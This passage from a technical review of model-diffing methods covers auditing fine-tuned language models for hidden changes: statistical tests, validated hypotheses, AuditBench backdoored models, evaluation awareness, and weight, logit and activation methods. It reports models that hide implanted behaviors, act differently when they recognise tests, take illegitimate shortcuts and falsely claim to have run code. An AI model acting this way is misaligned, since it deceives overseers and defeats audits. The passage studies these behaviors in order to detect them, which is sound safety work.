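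The side effects were therefore real findings, as the agents' designers say, but an auditor would still have wanted to know about the assumption. Ordinary fine-tuning also has side effects, and a method that finds only the most obvious ones could miss the most important change. The evidence on the agents comes from one fine-tuned model, because the team tried only one before setting this work aside. It suggests using diffing tools while building model organisms, so that the intended behavior is nearly the only difference between the finished model and the original.

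### Side effects of distillation, editing and unlearning

Pope and colleagues also applied their pipeline to three changes whose side effects nobody had listed:

- Reasoning distillation trains one model to imitate another's written reasoning. They compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with a version trained on reasoning from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.
- Knowledge editing alters a model's weights directly to change particular facts. They made ten such edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.
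- Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model. They used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter.

They used three prompt sets: the Persona statements, now covering 135 traits; BOLD, in which the model finishes sentences from Wikipedia; and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. The table gives averages over three runs.

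| Change | Prompt set | Hypotheses tested | Validated | Average AUC, own context | Average AUC, other contexts | Lowest validated AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Persona | 135 | 108 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Distillation | BOLD | 50 | 25.3 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Distillation | TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Editing | Persona | 135 | 41 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
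| Editing | BOLD | 50 | 37.3 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Editing | TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Unlearning | Persona | 135 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Unlearning | BOLD | 50 | 10 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Unlearning | TruthfulQA | 15 | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

#### The smallest effect the pipeline could confirm

The last column shows roughly how small a difference the pipeline could confirm. If the judge gave only yes-or-no scores, an AUC of 0.57 would mean a property was 14 percentage points more common in one model's responses, and 0.62 would mean 24 points. Smaller differences might exist, but a correct description of one would usually have failed these tests.

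This limit depends mainly on the number of responses the judge scores. With $N$ responses, half from each model, the AUC of a worthless hypothesis varies around 0.5 with a standard error of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{3N}}.$$

For unlearning, $N$ was 400, so the standard error was 0.029. On BOLD, 10 of 50 hypotheses passed, which means the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure accepted p-values up to 10/50 × 0.05, or 0.01. A one-sided p-value of 0.01 requires an AUC 2.33 standard errors above 0.5, which is 0.567. The lowest validated AUC was 0.569. Distillation has higher minimums largely because the judge scored only 120 responses per hypothesis. (For editing, it scored 200.)

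A hypothesis whose true AUC is at the threshold passes only about half the time. Reaching 80% power under the same conditions would require a true AUC of about 0.59 for unlearning on BOLD and 0.64 for distillation on Persona. A harmful behavior that appears in 3.4% of one model's responses and never in the other's gives a perfect yes-or-no judge an AUC of only 0.517. If the judge also gave the harmless responses varied scores, that variation would obscure the few harmful ones, and the pipeline would have almost no chance of confirming the behavior. The results in the table are therefore informative about common changes but provide little evidence about rare ones.

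#### What distillation changed

Distillation had the largest effects. The distilled model was more likely to stay on topic, reason step by step, describe itself as an AI and support human oversight. The original more often digressed into anecdotes, contradicted itself or endorsed harmful statements.

A conventional benchmark detected part of this. It measures how likely a model is to answer "Yes" rather than "No" to each Persona statement. For statements against LGBTQ rights, the probability of agreement fell by 0.32. For narcissistic statements, it rose by only 0.04, yet a hypothesis about the same statements had an AUC of 0.90. The distilled model agreed with them about as often as before, but it now analyzed what they meant instead of bluntly accepting or rejecting them. Across all traits, the change in the benchmark score was almost uncorrelated with the AUC.

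The emphasis on honesty and avoiding harm was a surprise, since the training was meant to improve reasoning. Pope and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1 passed on habits from its own training with human feedback. A simpler possibility is that training a model without chat training on almost any well-behaved assistant's text would have a similar effect. The original Llama model seems to have had no chat training, judging by its rambling answers. Comparing the distilled model with Llama's own chat version would help separate the two explanations.

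According to the pipeline's summary, the distilled model also occasionally adopted the Chinese government's framing of political topics. Few people would think to test a reasoning model for this, so it is a good example of what open-ended comparison can add. But this is one of the pipeline's untested themes, so it needs its own check.

#### What editing changed

Each edit was supposed to change one fact. One made the model answer that Abel Seyler was living in Tirana, Albania, when he died, and another that Mohammad Naseem was in Tajikistan when he died. The edits raised average accuracy on the edited questions from 36% to 98%. The Persona benchmark showed almost no side effects, with the probability of agreement shifting by about 0.015 on average.

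The full responses were very different. On BOLD, the edited model kept mentioning Albania, Belarus, Tajikistan and the Soviet Union, whatever the prompt was about. It recast entertainers as exiles or political prisoners, treated a baseball award as political dissent, and invented a prize for free expression in Prague. One hypothesis describing this drift had an AUC of 0.81 in its own context and 0.66 in others. The edited model also tended to turn questions into questionnaires, with rating scales and answer keys.

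This content is very plausibly linked to the places named in the edits, and the edits' question format might explain the questionnaires. Pope and colleagues did not test either explanation. One could test the first directly by repeating the edits with different places, such as Lima instead of Tirana, and seeing whether the model starts writing about Peru.

They also report ethical drift, in which the edited model more often justified deception, favored gaining power, and described a restricted testing environment as imprisonment. This would be the most important result for an alignment audit, but it is also the least certain. The hypothesis about imprisonment had an AUC of 0.58 in its own context, about the lowest that could pass, and 0.49 in others, which is no better than chance. A hypothesis about deception had AUCs of 0.58 and 0.52. These results justify a larger test with prompts written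 for the purpose, but they don't show that editing ten facts makes a model less ethical in general.

#### What unlearning changed

None of the 135 hypotheses from the Persona statements passed for the model trained to forget Harry Potter. Pope and colleagues take this as a sign that the pipeline doesn't report differences that don't exist. They report no comparison of a model with itself, so this result is the closest they come to measuring false alarms.

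No hypothesis passed, but that doesn't prove that the model's apparent values stayed the same. To pass on its own, a single hypothesis among the 135 would need an AUC of about 0.60, equivalent to a property about 20 percentage points more common in one model. The average AUC of 0.50 over all 135 hypotheses is better evidence, since it means that on average the descriptions told the models apart no better than chance.

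On BOLD, an average of 10 of the 50 hypotheses passed. The changed model more often left blanks, asked the user to supply the missing word, or gave vague or wrong answers. For instance, where the original would give the date a church adopted its name, the changed model might give no date. The effect was mild, and the highest AUC was 0.64.

This finding depends heavily on the judge. About 10 hypotheses passed across all three prompt sets with the usual judge, but the totals were one and two with two other judges. The blanks, at least, are easy to check without a judge by searching the responses for underscores.

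Some differences may also have gone undetected on TruthfulQA. The proposer sometimes described the models' mistakes without making clear which model was more reliable, or got this backward. The judge could then tell the models' responses apart but attributed them to the wrong models, giving an AUC below 0.5. The test accepts only hypotheses with an AUC above 0.5, so it discards these. The average AUC on this prompt set was 0.47.

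No validated hypothesis mentioned Harry Potter. The pipeline found some of the unintended damage but missed the known change, because the prompts gave the models little reason to discuss him.

### Comparing versions of Gemini

Commercial updates are closer to what most auditors would examine. Kempf and colleagues compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview from September 2025 and found changes that nobody had previously documented. Besides the increase in tables described earlier, the preview used more headings and mathematical notation, and less continuous prose. A text search confirmed that the share of responses with formatted equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%.

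The differences were mostly of degree. Hypotheses from the language-model method averaged 63.4% accuracy, compared with more than 87% for each of the two fine-tuned models. The sparse autoencoder method did better, at 72.3%, perhaps because it can pick out particular symbols. It described the tables by the characters that draw their lines, while the other method described them as a way to organize information.

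Kempf and colleagues also searched for the tokens on which the two versions disagreed most. They gave both versions the same partial response, measured how much their predictions for the next token differed, and favored places where each version was confident. They then had each version continue from each of these places 20 times. This search for the strongest statistical signal mainly found formatting differences, which could separate the two versions perfectly and still be uninteresting. In one case, the preview always opened a formula with two dollar signs, and the stable version always used one. In another, the preview used headings and the stable version used bold text.

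The agents from Google DeepMind compared three other pairs and produced nearly 50 findings for each. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the three most interesting per pair, which included the following:

| Models compared | Reported difference |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | When refusing requests about weapons or severe violence, 2.5 Pro often added a suicide helpline. 3 Pro did so only if the user mentioned self-harm. |
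| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | Asked for a fast way to compute Fibonacci numbers, each version consistently chose a different algorithm. |
| Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.0 refused unsafe requests with a stock phrase. 2.5 sometimes complied, and otherwise explained its refusal and offered alternatives. |
| Gemini 2.5 and 3 Flash | 3 Flash met exact word and character limits that 2.5 Flash often missed. |
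| Gemini 2.5 and 3 Flash | In stories about a brave person in some profession, 3 Flash always wrote about men and often named them "Elias Thorne". 2.5 Flash varied both. |

These findings are more specific than those from a fixed prompt set, because the agents could keep asking about anything that looked odd. A general collection of user requests would contain few demands for exactly 41 characters. Many of the findings are trivial, but a safety team would want to know that a newer model sometimes complies with requests its predecessor refused. The researchers confirmed findings with spot checks but did not report how often each difference occurs on held-out prompts. Before acting on the change in refusals, a developer would need to send both versions a fresh set of unsafe requests and count how many each one answers.

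## Differences that the sampled responses do not show

Methods based on classifiers, kernels or natural-language hypotheses all compare the responses that models give to a chosen set of prompts. If none of those prompts brings out a changed behavior, none of these methods can detect the change, however many responses the auditor collects. For this reason, Pope and colleagues' pipeline failed to detect that a model had lost knowledge of Harry Potter.

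### A trigger in one prompt out of 10,000

Suppose a fine-tuned model gives harmful advice whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, and otherwise writes exactly like the original. If the phrase occurs in 1 of 10,000 ordinary prompts, the chance that a random sample of 1,000 prompts contains it at least once is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{1000}\approx 9.5\%.$$

A 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful response would take about 30,000 prompts, but a single harmful response is weak statistical evidence. As in the earlier example, Fisher's exact test needs at least five harmful responses, all from the fine-tuned model, to find a significant difference. Reaching 80% power would therefore take about 67,000 prompts, each sent to both models.

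Sampling each prompt repeatedly takes fewer resources, but it helps only if the phrase is in the prompt set. Suppose the auditor collects nine responses per prompt from each model. If all nine of the fine-tuned model's responses to one prompt are harmful and none of the original's are, the p-value is 1 in 48,620, which is small enough to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 prompts. But there is a 90.5% chance that the set doesn't contain the phrase, and in that case the auditor would not find the difference by collecting nine million responses to the same prompts instead of nine thousand.

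The auditor could instead use targeted prompts, listing 100 possible triggers, such as topics, languages or professions, and writing ten prompts for each. If one of the guesses is right, ten harmful responses from one model against none from the other give a p-value of about 5 in a million, which remains clearly significant after a correction for 100 tests. This still takes 1,000 prompts, but the chance of detection now depends on whether the list includes the trigger, not on how often users mention it. If the list has a one-in-three chance of including it, the auditor is more than three times as likely to succeed as with random prompts.

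To estimate the rate of harmful advice in ordinary use, the auditor has to multiply the rate on targeted prompts by the share of ordinary prompts that contain the trigger. Here the result is only 0.01%, but at that rate a service that answers 50 million prompts a day would still give harmful advice 5,000 times a day.

*AuditBench* provides some evidence of how much the choice of prompts matters. Its developers gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviors. In each run, an agent questioned one version, without access to the original model, and made ten guesses about the behavior. Using ordinary chat, the agent made at least one correct guess in 35.5% of runs. Letting the agent prompt the model with raw text to continue, outside the chat format, made almost no difference. When a second model wrote many varied openings for that text, the success rate rose to 58.0%, the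 highest of any tool in the study.

No single source of prompts was best for every behavior. The researchers also gave the agent conversations from Petri, a tool that expands prepared instructions into test scenarios. The agent detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with these conversations, compared with 17 using only its own prompts. It detected a behavior concerning animal welfare in 37 runs with Petri's conversations and 60 without them.

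### Unspoken beliefs and recognized tests

Behavior with a rare trigger is easy to see once the right prompt comes up, but a belief that the model never states may leave no visible sign in most responses. For example, the agents in *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* also failed to detect the belief of the model that assumed its user was a woman. To reveal such a belief, an auditor needs to ask questions whose answers depend on it, which requires already suspecting the belief.

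A third problem arises when a model recognizes a test and behaves differently because of it. Even with the right prompts, the auditor may then see responses that users would not get. Recent models often recognize tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview by the policy group IAPS, reports that in testing by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that awareness of a test appeared to shape a choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models.

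In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the evaluation measured changed success rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct.

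This can distort a comparison between two models. In a small, tentative experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to take an illegitimate shortcut. Fable 5.1 took it 57% of the time and Fable 5.2 34%. After peralice added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behavior, the rates were 53% and 7%. The difference between the models thus doubled, from 23 to 46 percentage points, because of a single sentence in the prompt. (That sentence comes close to stating the test's objective, which may be why it had an effect when Hsu and Arnesen's plainer statement did not.)

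An auditor can check for this by repeating the comparison on prompts from real use, if the developer will share them. Even developers with full access remain unsure how large the problem is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### What more access provides

An auditor who has both models' weights already knows that they differ, but still has to work out what the change does. Several methods look for the answer in parts of the model that sampled text reveals only indirectly. They differ in the access they need and in what they produce:

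| Method | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Logit differences | Both models' scores for every possible next token | Description, as a list of words |
| Main component of the weight change | Both models' weights | Description |
| Contrastive decoding | Token scores from the changed model and a reference model | Description |
| Activation differences | Both models' weights | Description |
| Scoring the weight change | The weight change and examples of harmful ones | Detection score for known kinds of change |
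| Brief extra training | The changed model's weights and a control model | Test for one named behavior |
| Trained self-reports | Weights and many other fine-tuned models | Description, plus a verdict on safety with a measured accuracy |

None of the descriptions comes with a p-value, so the auditor still has to test them on the changed model's actual responses.

### Words that became more likely

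A model computes the probability of each token from a score called a logit, but a sampled response shows only the chosen tokens. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "chocolate" at one position from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000. Even if the word had the higher probability at every position, it would probably not appear in 30,000 sampled tokens. But its logit has risen by $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, relative to the logits of the other tokens, and an auditor with access to the logits can see this immediately.

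Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, search for such words as follows:

1. Run both models on 1,000 passages of ordinary web text and record the logits at the first 30 positions of each passage.
2. At each position, subtract the original model's logits from the fine-tuned model's and list the 100 tokens that rose most.
3. Count how many of the 30,000 lists contain each token, and keep the 100 most frequent tokens.

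Neither model has to write anything, so the changed behavior doesn't have to occur.

The researchers tried this on a Llama model trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the systems that score responses during training. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs. In an earlier auditing exercise with a model of this kind, some teams failed to find its objective even after tens of hours. The list from *Diff Mining* contained words related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, including "chocolate", the programming language "Kotlin" and the names of several chemical elements. Several of the highest-ranked tokens were forms of "AI", the subject all the beliefs shared.

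These words are good leads, but an auditor who saw only "chocolate" wouldn't know that the model might add it to recipes. Some words that match beliefs on the list, such as "Math" and "Tech", could easily appear for other reasons. The method always returns 100 tokens, even if the fine-tuning was harmless, so returning them is not evidence of a problem.

The range of texts still matters, though less than with sampled responses. Spanish or multilingual text brought up color words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and a set of mathematics problems revealed a belief about writing probabilities as odds. An auditor who used only English web text could have missed both. The two models must also share a tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens.

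### Differences in the weights

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, tested two methods on AuditBench's 56 models. The first uses the weight changes directly. If fine-tuning changes a matrix of weights by $\Delta W$, singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the change as a sum of simple parts,

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots,$$

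ordered from strongest to weakest. Each part responds to one pattern in its input, $v_i$, by adding one pattern to the output, $u_i$, and $\sigma_i$ is its strength. The auditor keeps only the first part of every matrix, adds it to the original model, and asks the resulting model about any unusual habits.

A blog post on the method, *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, explains why one part might be enough. The stable rank of a matrix is $\sum_i \sigma_i^2/\sigma_1^2$, which equals 1 if there is only one part. In the AuditBench model the post examines most closely, most values were between 1 and 2. At a stable rank of 1.5, the first part accounts for two-thirds of the total squared strength. The post speculates that the first part contains the hidden behavior and that weaker parts contain the later training against admitting it.

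In the post's experiment, GPT-5 read each model's answers to 15 general prompts and made ten guesses at its behavior. It succeeded for 85% to 98% of the models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it, but only 18% to 38% of those that had learned it from example conversations. A likely reason is that models trained on descriptions can describe themselves better. Before any training against admitting their behavior, they admitted it 59% of the time, while the others did so 10.5% of the time.

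The gain from having the weights is smaller than these figures suggest. AuditBench's best method without access to the weights succeeded 83% to 87% of the time on the document-trained models. Its agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, so part of the improvement may come from GPT-5 being better at guessing. The benchmark also favors the method that uses the weights, because each model has exactly one hidden behavior. For a model with the 52 false beliefs, keeping one part revealed none of them, and keeping two or three parts revealed three of the beliefs.

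The paper's second method, contrastive decoding, exaggerates the difference between two models while generating text. A common form adds a multiple of the logit difference to the changed model's own logits:

$$\ell_{\text{new}} = \ell_{\text{changed}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{changed}} - \ell_{\text{reference}}).$$

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.1% in the changed model and 0.01% in the reference, and the other tokens are almost unaffected. With $\alpha = 2$, its probability rises to about 9%, so it will soon appear in samples. This method performed as well as the first one on AuditBench, and it also worked when a reference with a safety prompt replaced the original model. However, Kocher and colleagues point out that if the relevant tokens are extremely unlikely, an $\alpha$ large enough to bring them out can make the text incoherent. The amplified text also doesn't show how often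 the behavior occurs without amplification.

Other methods that use the weights detect a problem without describing it. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) scores weight changes by how much they resemble those from harmful fine-tuning. For backdoors, the score initially had an AUC of 0.232, so it usually ranked the backdoored models as less suspicious than the others. After the researchers added reference examples of backdoor training, the AUC rose to 0.721. The method needs no prompts, but it can miss kinds of harmful training that are not among its reference examples.

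The method in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* tests for a behavior that the auditor names in advance. The auditor briefly trains 3% to 25% of the model's weights on that behavior, which then emerges more strongly in a model that already had the tendency than in a control. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B. It also worked on behaviors that nobody had implanted, such as a Qwen model's habit of claiming to have run code when it couldn't. Training too large a share of the weights removes the difference, presumably because any model can then learn the behavior.

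### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000}\big(h^{\text{tuned}}_{ij} - h^{\text{original}}_{ij}\big),$$

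where $h_{ij}$ is the list of activations at token $j$ of text $i$, taken from the middle of the model. Averaging cancels much of what is specific to each text and leaves any shift that fine-tuning adds everywhere. The researchers then translated $\bar\delta_j$ into its most closely related words. They also added it back to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model was writing, which exaggerates the shift.

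One of their models was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 trained on risky financial advice, like the one Kempf and colleagues examined. The related words included "stocks", "options" and "investments", and a request for a joke about a barista produced investment tips. Kempf and colleagues' comparison of responses had given only weak evidence that the training data was about finance. The method also revealed a preference for cats in another model, which had learned it from number sequences.

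Across 33 model organisms, a GPT-5 agent with this information and five test prompts identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning 91% of the time and the details 30% of the time. An agent with 50 prompts and no access to activations identified the broad purpose 39% of the time and the details 1% of the time.

Minder and colleagues themselves raise the main objection to these results, that narrow model organisms are unrealistically easy. When every training example concerns cake, a model can improve its predictions by favoring cake in every context. Their evidence supports this explanation. Removing the shift made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data but made two of the three tested better at predicting ordinary text. Broad chat training left little or no trace. Mixing in one unrelated document for every training document was enough to make the agents fail, although it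 sometimes also weakened what the model learned.

This objection weakens the case for using the method on a developer's main training, which covers many subjects. It matters less for a model that a company has fine-tuned on a single topic, where a strong trace is quite plausible. Unrelated training data seems to weaken logit differences less. Kocher and colleagues mixed in up to two unrelated documents per training document, and at every ratio their method found more relevant words than activation differences did and gave an agent more useful clues.

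### Asking the model what changed

A fine-tuned model might also be able to report its own changes. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, tested this on 213 fine-tuned models downloaded from a public site. Most studies of self-reports use behaviors that researchers implanted on purpose, but any change in these models' safety could be an accidental side effect.

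The researchers sent 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as cyberattacks and fraud, to each fine-tuned model and its original. A judge scored how far each response complied, from 1 to 5, and the change in each category's average score determined whether the correct answer was safer, riskier or unchanged. They then asked the models how their safety had changed. They also trained an introspection adapter, a small addition to the weights that teaches a model to answer such questions, and tested it on fine-tuned models that were not used in its training. For comparison, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input. The table shows how often each method got the direction right.

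| Method | Qwen, familiar categories | Gemma, familiar categories | Qwen, new categories | Gemma, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 12.9% | 29.4% | 22.3% | 31.8% |
| Random guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 64.6% | 53.7% | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Probe | 66.4% | 50.9% | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Introspection adapter | 72.6% | 60.6% | 56.3% | 51.9% |

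Without special training, the models did worse than random guessing. The adapter beat always giving the most common answer by only 7 or 8 percentage points in three of the four comparisons and by less than one in the fourth. Only about a tenth of the 213 models were in the test set, so even these gains are uncertain.

The adapter can also write a report of 200 to 300 words, which a probe can't do. A language model rated these reports as much more complete and accurate than what the models wrote without the adapter. An auditor could use a report as a source of hypotheses, but shouldn't treat a reassuring one as evidence of safety, because training can easily change how a model describes itself. Anthropic found that AuditBench's document-trained models admitted their hidden behavior on more than 50% of test prompts before they were trained against admissions, and on less than 2% after the stronger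 form of that training.

Prompt coverage also limits self-reports. The correct answers used to train the adapter were based on responses to the 1,523 requests, all of which were openly harmful. A model that had become less safe only in response to innocent-looking questions would have counted as unchanged, and the adapter would have learned to report no change.

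## Combining tests and descriptions in one audit

A statistical test can detect a change that nobody has described, and a description can identify a rare behavior that a general test would miss. An auditor who can sample from both models can combine the two methods in one audit. Researchers have tried most of the parts separately, but the order of the steps below, the parallel tests for alignment and the division of the error budget are proposals.

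Before collecting any responses, the auditor writes down a few alignment hypotheses, such as "deceives the user", "gives harmful advice" and "resists human oversight", and fixes the judge's instructions. The audit then has six steps:

1. Compare the original model with itself, to calibrate the tests.
2. Run a sensitive overall test of the original model against the fine-tuned one.
3. Find the groups of prompts where the difference is largest.
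4. Train a classifier, give a language model the responses that it separates most confidently, and ask for hypotheses.
5. Validate the hypotheses on prompts that no earlier step has used.
6. Measure how much of the detectable difference the validated hypotheses explain.

The auditor tests the alignment hypotheses whatever the overall test shows.

### From calibration to hypotheses

For the self-comparison, the auditor samples the original model twice, collecting the second batch alongside the fine-tuned model's responses and on the same software. Gao and colleagues drew pairs of samples from their reference model 1,000 times to estimate how large the kernel distance becomes by chance. They note that shuffling labels needs fewer samples but may reduce power somewhat. In 20 self-comparisons at the 5% level, a sound test raises one false alarm on average. It would raise four or more only 1.6%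 of the time, so that many suggests a fault such as mismatched sampling settings. The auditor should also run the hypothesis writer and the judge on the two batches, because any difference the judge confirms there is false.

The overall test will usually reject for a fine-tuned model, so the distance matters more than the p-value. It also helps to locate the change. Gao and colleagues' kernel scores only pairs of responses to the same prompt, which makes the squared distance an average over prompts. The auditor can therefore split it by group:

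$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \sum_g \pi_g\,\mathrm{MMD}^2_g,$$

where $\pi_g$ is the group's share of the prompt set. Suppose there are five equal groups and the overall value is 0.02. If medical questions have a value of 0.08 and the other groups average 0.005, medical questions contribute 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.016, or 80% of the total.

The proposer should then read many medical responses, but it should also read responses from the other groups and propose at least a few hypotheses for every group. The squared distance shrinks with the square of a behavior's rate, so a group where only a few percent of answers contain harmful advice could rank near the bottom.

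Groups also matter when a difference changes direction between them. A fine-tuned model might become more cautious about medicine and less cautious about finance, and the two changes could cancel in the average. Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, developed two methods for finding hypotheses that hold within groups the researcher specifies. One lets each feature of the text have a different effect in each group. On artificial collections of US congressional bill summaries, only this method recovered differences that reversed between two periods. The other method subtracts each group's average and gives small groups extra weight. When the relevant topics were rare in one collection, its descriptions scored 0.73 for similarity to the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for the same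 approach without these adjustments. The paper's real data were political speeches and classroom transcripts, so both methods still need testing on model responses.

In step 4, the classifier should not score responses it trained on, because it may have memorized them. The auditor can train it on four-fifths of the data, score the remaining fifth, and rotate until every response has a score. The 2022 system by Zhong and colleagues also chose its examples with a classifier. One weakness of this method is that the responses the classifier is most confident about tend to show the most obvious difference. For the Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, those would probably be the shortest answers. Comparing only responses of similar length would help. Giving the proposer the classifier's mistakes in later rounds, as VibeCheck does, would also help.

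### How much the descriptions explain

Validated hypotheses describe part of the change, but the list doesn't show how large a part. To estimate this, the auditor trains two classifiers to identify the model that wrote a response. One receives the full text. The other receives only the judge's scores for the validated hypotheses, one number for each. If $A_{\text{full}}$ and $A_{\text{desc}}$ are their accuracies on new responses, the explained share is

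$$\frac{A_{\text{desc}} - \tfrac12}{A_{\text{full}} - \tfrac12}.$$

With accuracies of 70% for the full text and 62% for the descriptions, the advantages over chance (50%) are 20 and 12 percentage points. The descriptions therefore account for 12/20, or 60%, of the detected advantage, and 40% is unexplained.

*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) introduced this ratio as a "completeness score", which measures how accurate a neural network remains when it has access only to a given set of concepts. *CEBaB* (2022) applied the score to text classifiers and found that four concepts (food, service, ambiance and noise) scored above 0.9 for every model.

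#### Why the share depends on both classifiers

A weak full-text classifier makes the descriptions look more complete. In the example, the share would rise to 80% if the classifier reached 65% and fall to 40% if it reached 80%, with no change in the descriptions. With little training data, the full-text classifier can do worse than the descriptions, which gives a share above 100%.

The description classifier also has to account for how the scores interact. Yeh and colleagues give an abstract example that can be adapted to language models. Suppose the original model always uses either both an opening greeting and a closing summary or neither, while the fine-tuned model always uses exactly one. If both models use each habit half the time, neither score alone helps distinguish them, but the two scores together identify the model every time. A logistic regression on the two scores would do no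 better than chance, because it only adds up their separate effects.

If the judge's scores reflect cues that the hypotheses don't mention, the share will be too high, so the auditor should repeat the calculation with the no-hypothesis control.

Both classifiers must also do the same task. VibeCheck's judges compare two answers to the same prompt, and it is easier to tell which of two answers came from a given model than to identify the source of a single answer. If the scores are normally distributed, an accuracy of 70% on single responses corresponds to about 77% on pairs, and 62% to about 67%. An auditor who compared 67% on pairs with 70% on single responses would report a share of more than 80% instead of 60%.

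The estimate is also fairly noisy. With 2,000 held-out responses, a share of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 72%, assuming the two accuracies are independent.

#### What researchers have measured

Dunlap and colleagues trained classifiers of the second kind, using vibes as the descriptions. In the comparison of Llama-3-70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, a classifier using a fixed list of ten common traits identified the model 72.1% of the time. With VibeCheck's tailored descriptions, accuracy was 68.7% after one round and 80.3% after three, so they beat the fixed list only after further rounds that drew on the errors. To calculate what share of a full-text classifier's above-chance accuracy these descriptions recover, an auditor would need that classifier's accuracy on the same pairs. The share would be 67% if the full-text classifier were 95% accurate, and 87% if it were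 85% accurate.

In two other comparisons, the vibes were accurate enough to set a lower limit on how much of any classifier's advantage over chance they captured, because no classifier can exceed 100%. Vibes identified the model 97.1% of the time for math solutions by GPT-4o and Llama-405B, and 99.1% of the time for image captions by GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5 Flash, so they captured at least 94% and 98% of that advantage. However, these models had obviously different styles (Llama, for instance, put a heading on each step of a solution), and a lightly fine-tuned model would be harder to identify.

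Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, show where the unexplained part can arise. Their system, HypotheSAEs, looks for properties of a text that predict an outcome, such as whether people click on a headline. It starts from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and converts it into the features of a sparse autoencoder. It then keeps the 20 most predictive features and has a language model describe each one. Movva and colleagues measured how well they could predict the outcome after each step, on three datasets that had nothing to do with comparing language models:

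- For news headlines, most of the loss came from replacing the embedding with features, which lowered the AUC by 0.08. The 20 descriptions reached an AUC of 0.69. Unless a later step raised the AUC, they carried at most 71% of the embedding's advantage over chance.
- For restaurant reviews, most of the loss came from putting the features into words. The explained part of the variation in star ratings fell by 0.06, to 0.76.
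- For congressional speeches, the wording lost nothing. The only loss came from keeping 20 features out of 4,096, so more hypotheses would probably have helped.

No significant headline hypothesis had an AUC above 0.58 on its own, so descriptions that are weak individually can be useful together. The wording of each description also matters. In another experiment on the restaurant reviews, Movva and colleagues wrote ten descriptions of each of 20 features. The descriptions that best matched their features explained 76% of the variation in ratings, while those that matched worst explained 61%.

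They also prove a limit on how much the wording can lose. Let $Y$ be 1 if the fine-tuned model wrote a response and 0 if the original did. Let $Z$ be 1 when a feature is active and $\hat Z$ be 1 when its description fits. The separation score of the feature is $S(Z) = |\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=0]|$, and $S(\hat Z)$ is defined in the same way. Then

$$|S(\hat Z) - S(Z)| \le \frac{1-\min(\text{recall},\,\text{precision})}{\min(\Pr[\hat Z=0],\,\Pr[Z=0])}.$$

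Recall is how often the description fits when the feature is active, and precision is how often the feature is active when the description fits. Suppose both models wrote the same number of responses, a feature is active in 10% of all responses, and the fine-tuned model wrote 80% of that 10%. The fine-tuned model then wrote about 47% of the rest, so the feature's separation score is 0.33. If recall and precision are both 90%, the right-hand side is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, and the description's score is at least 0.22.

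#### A high share can hide a serious omission

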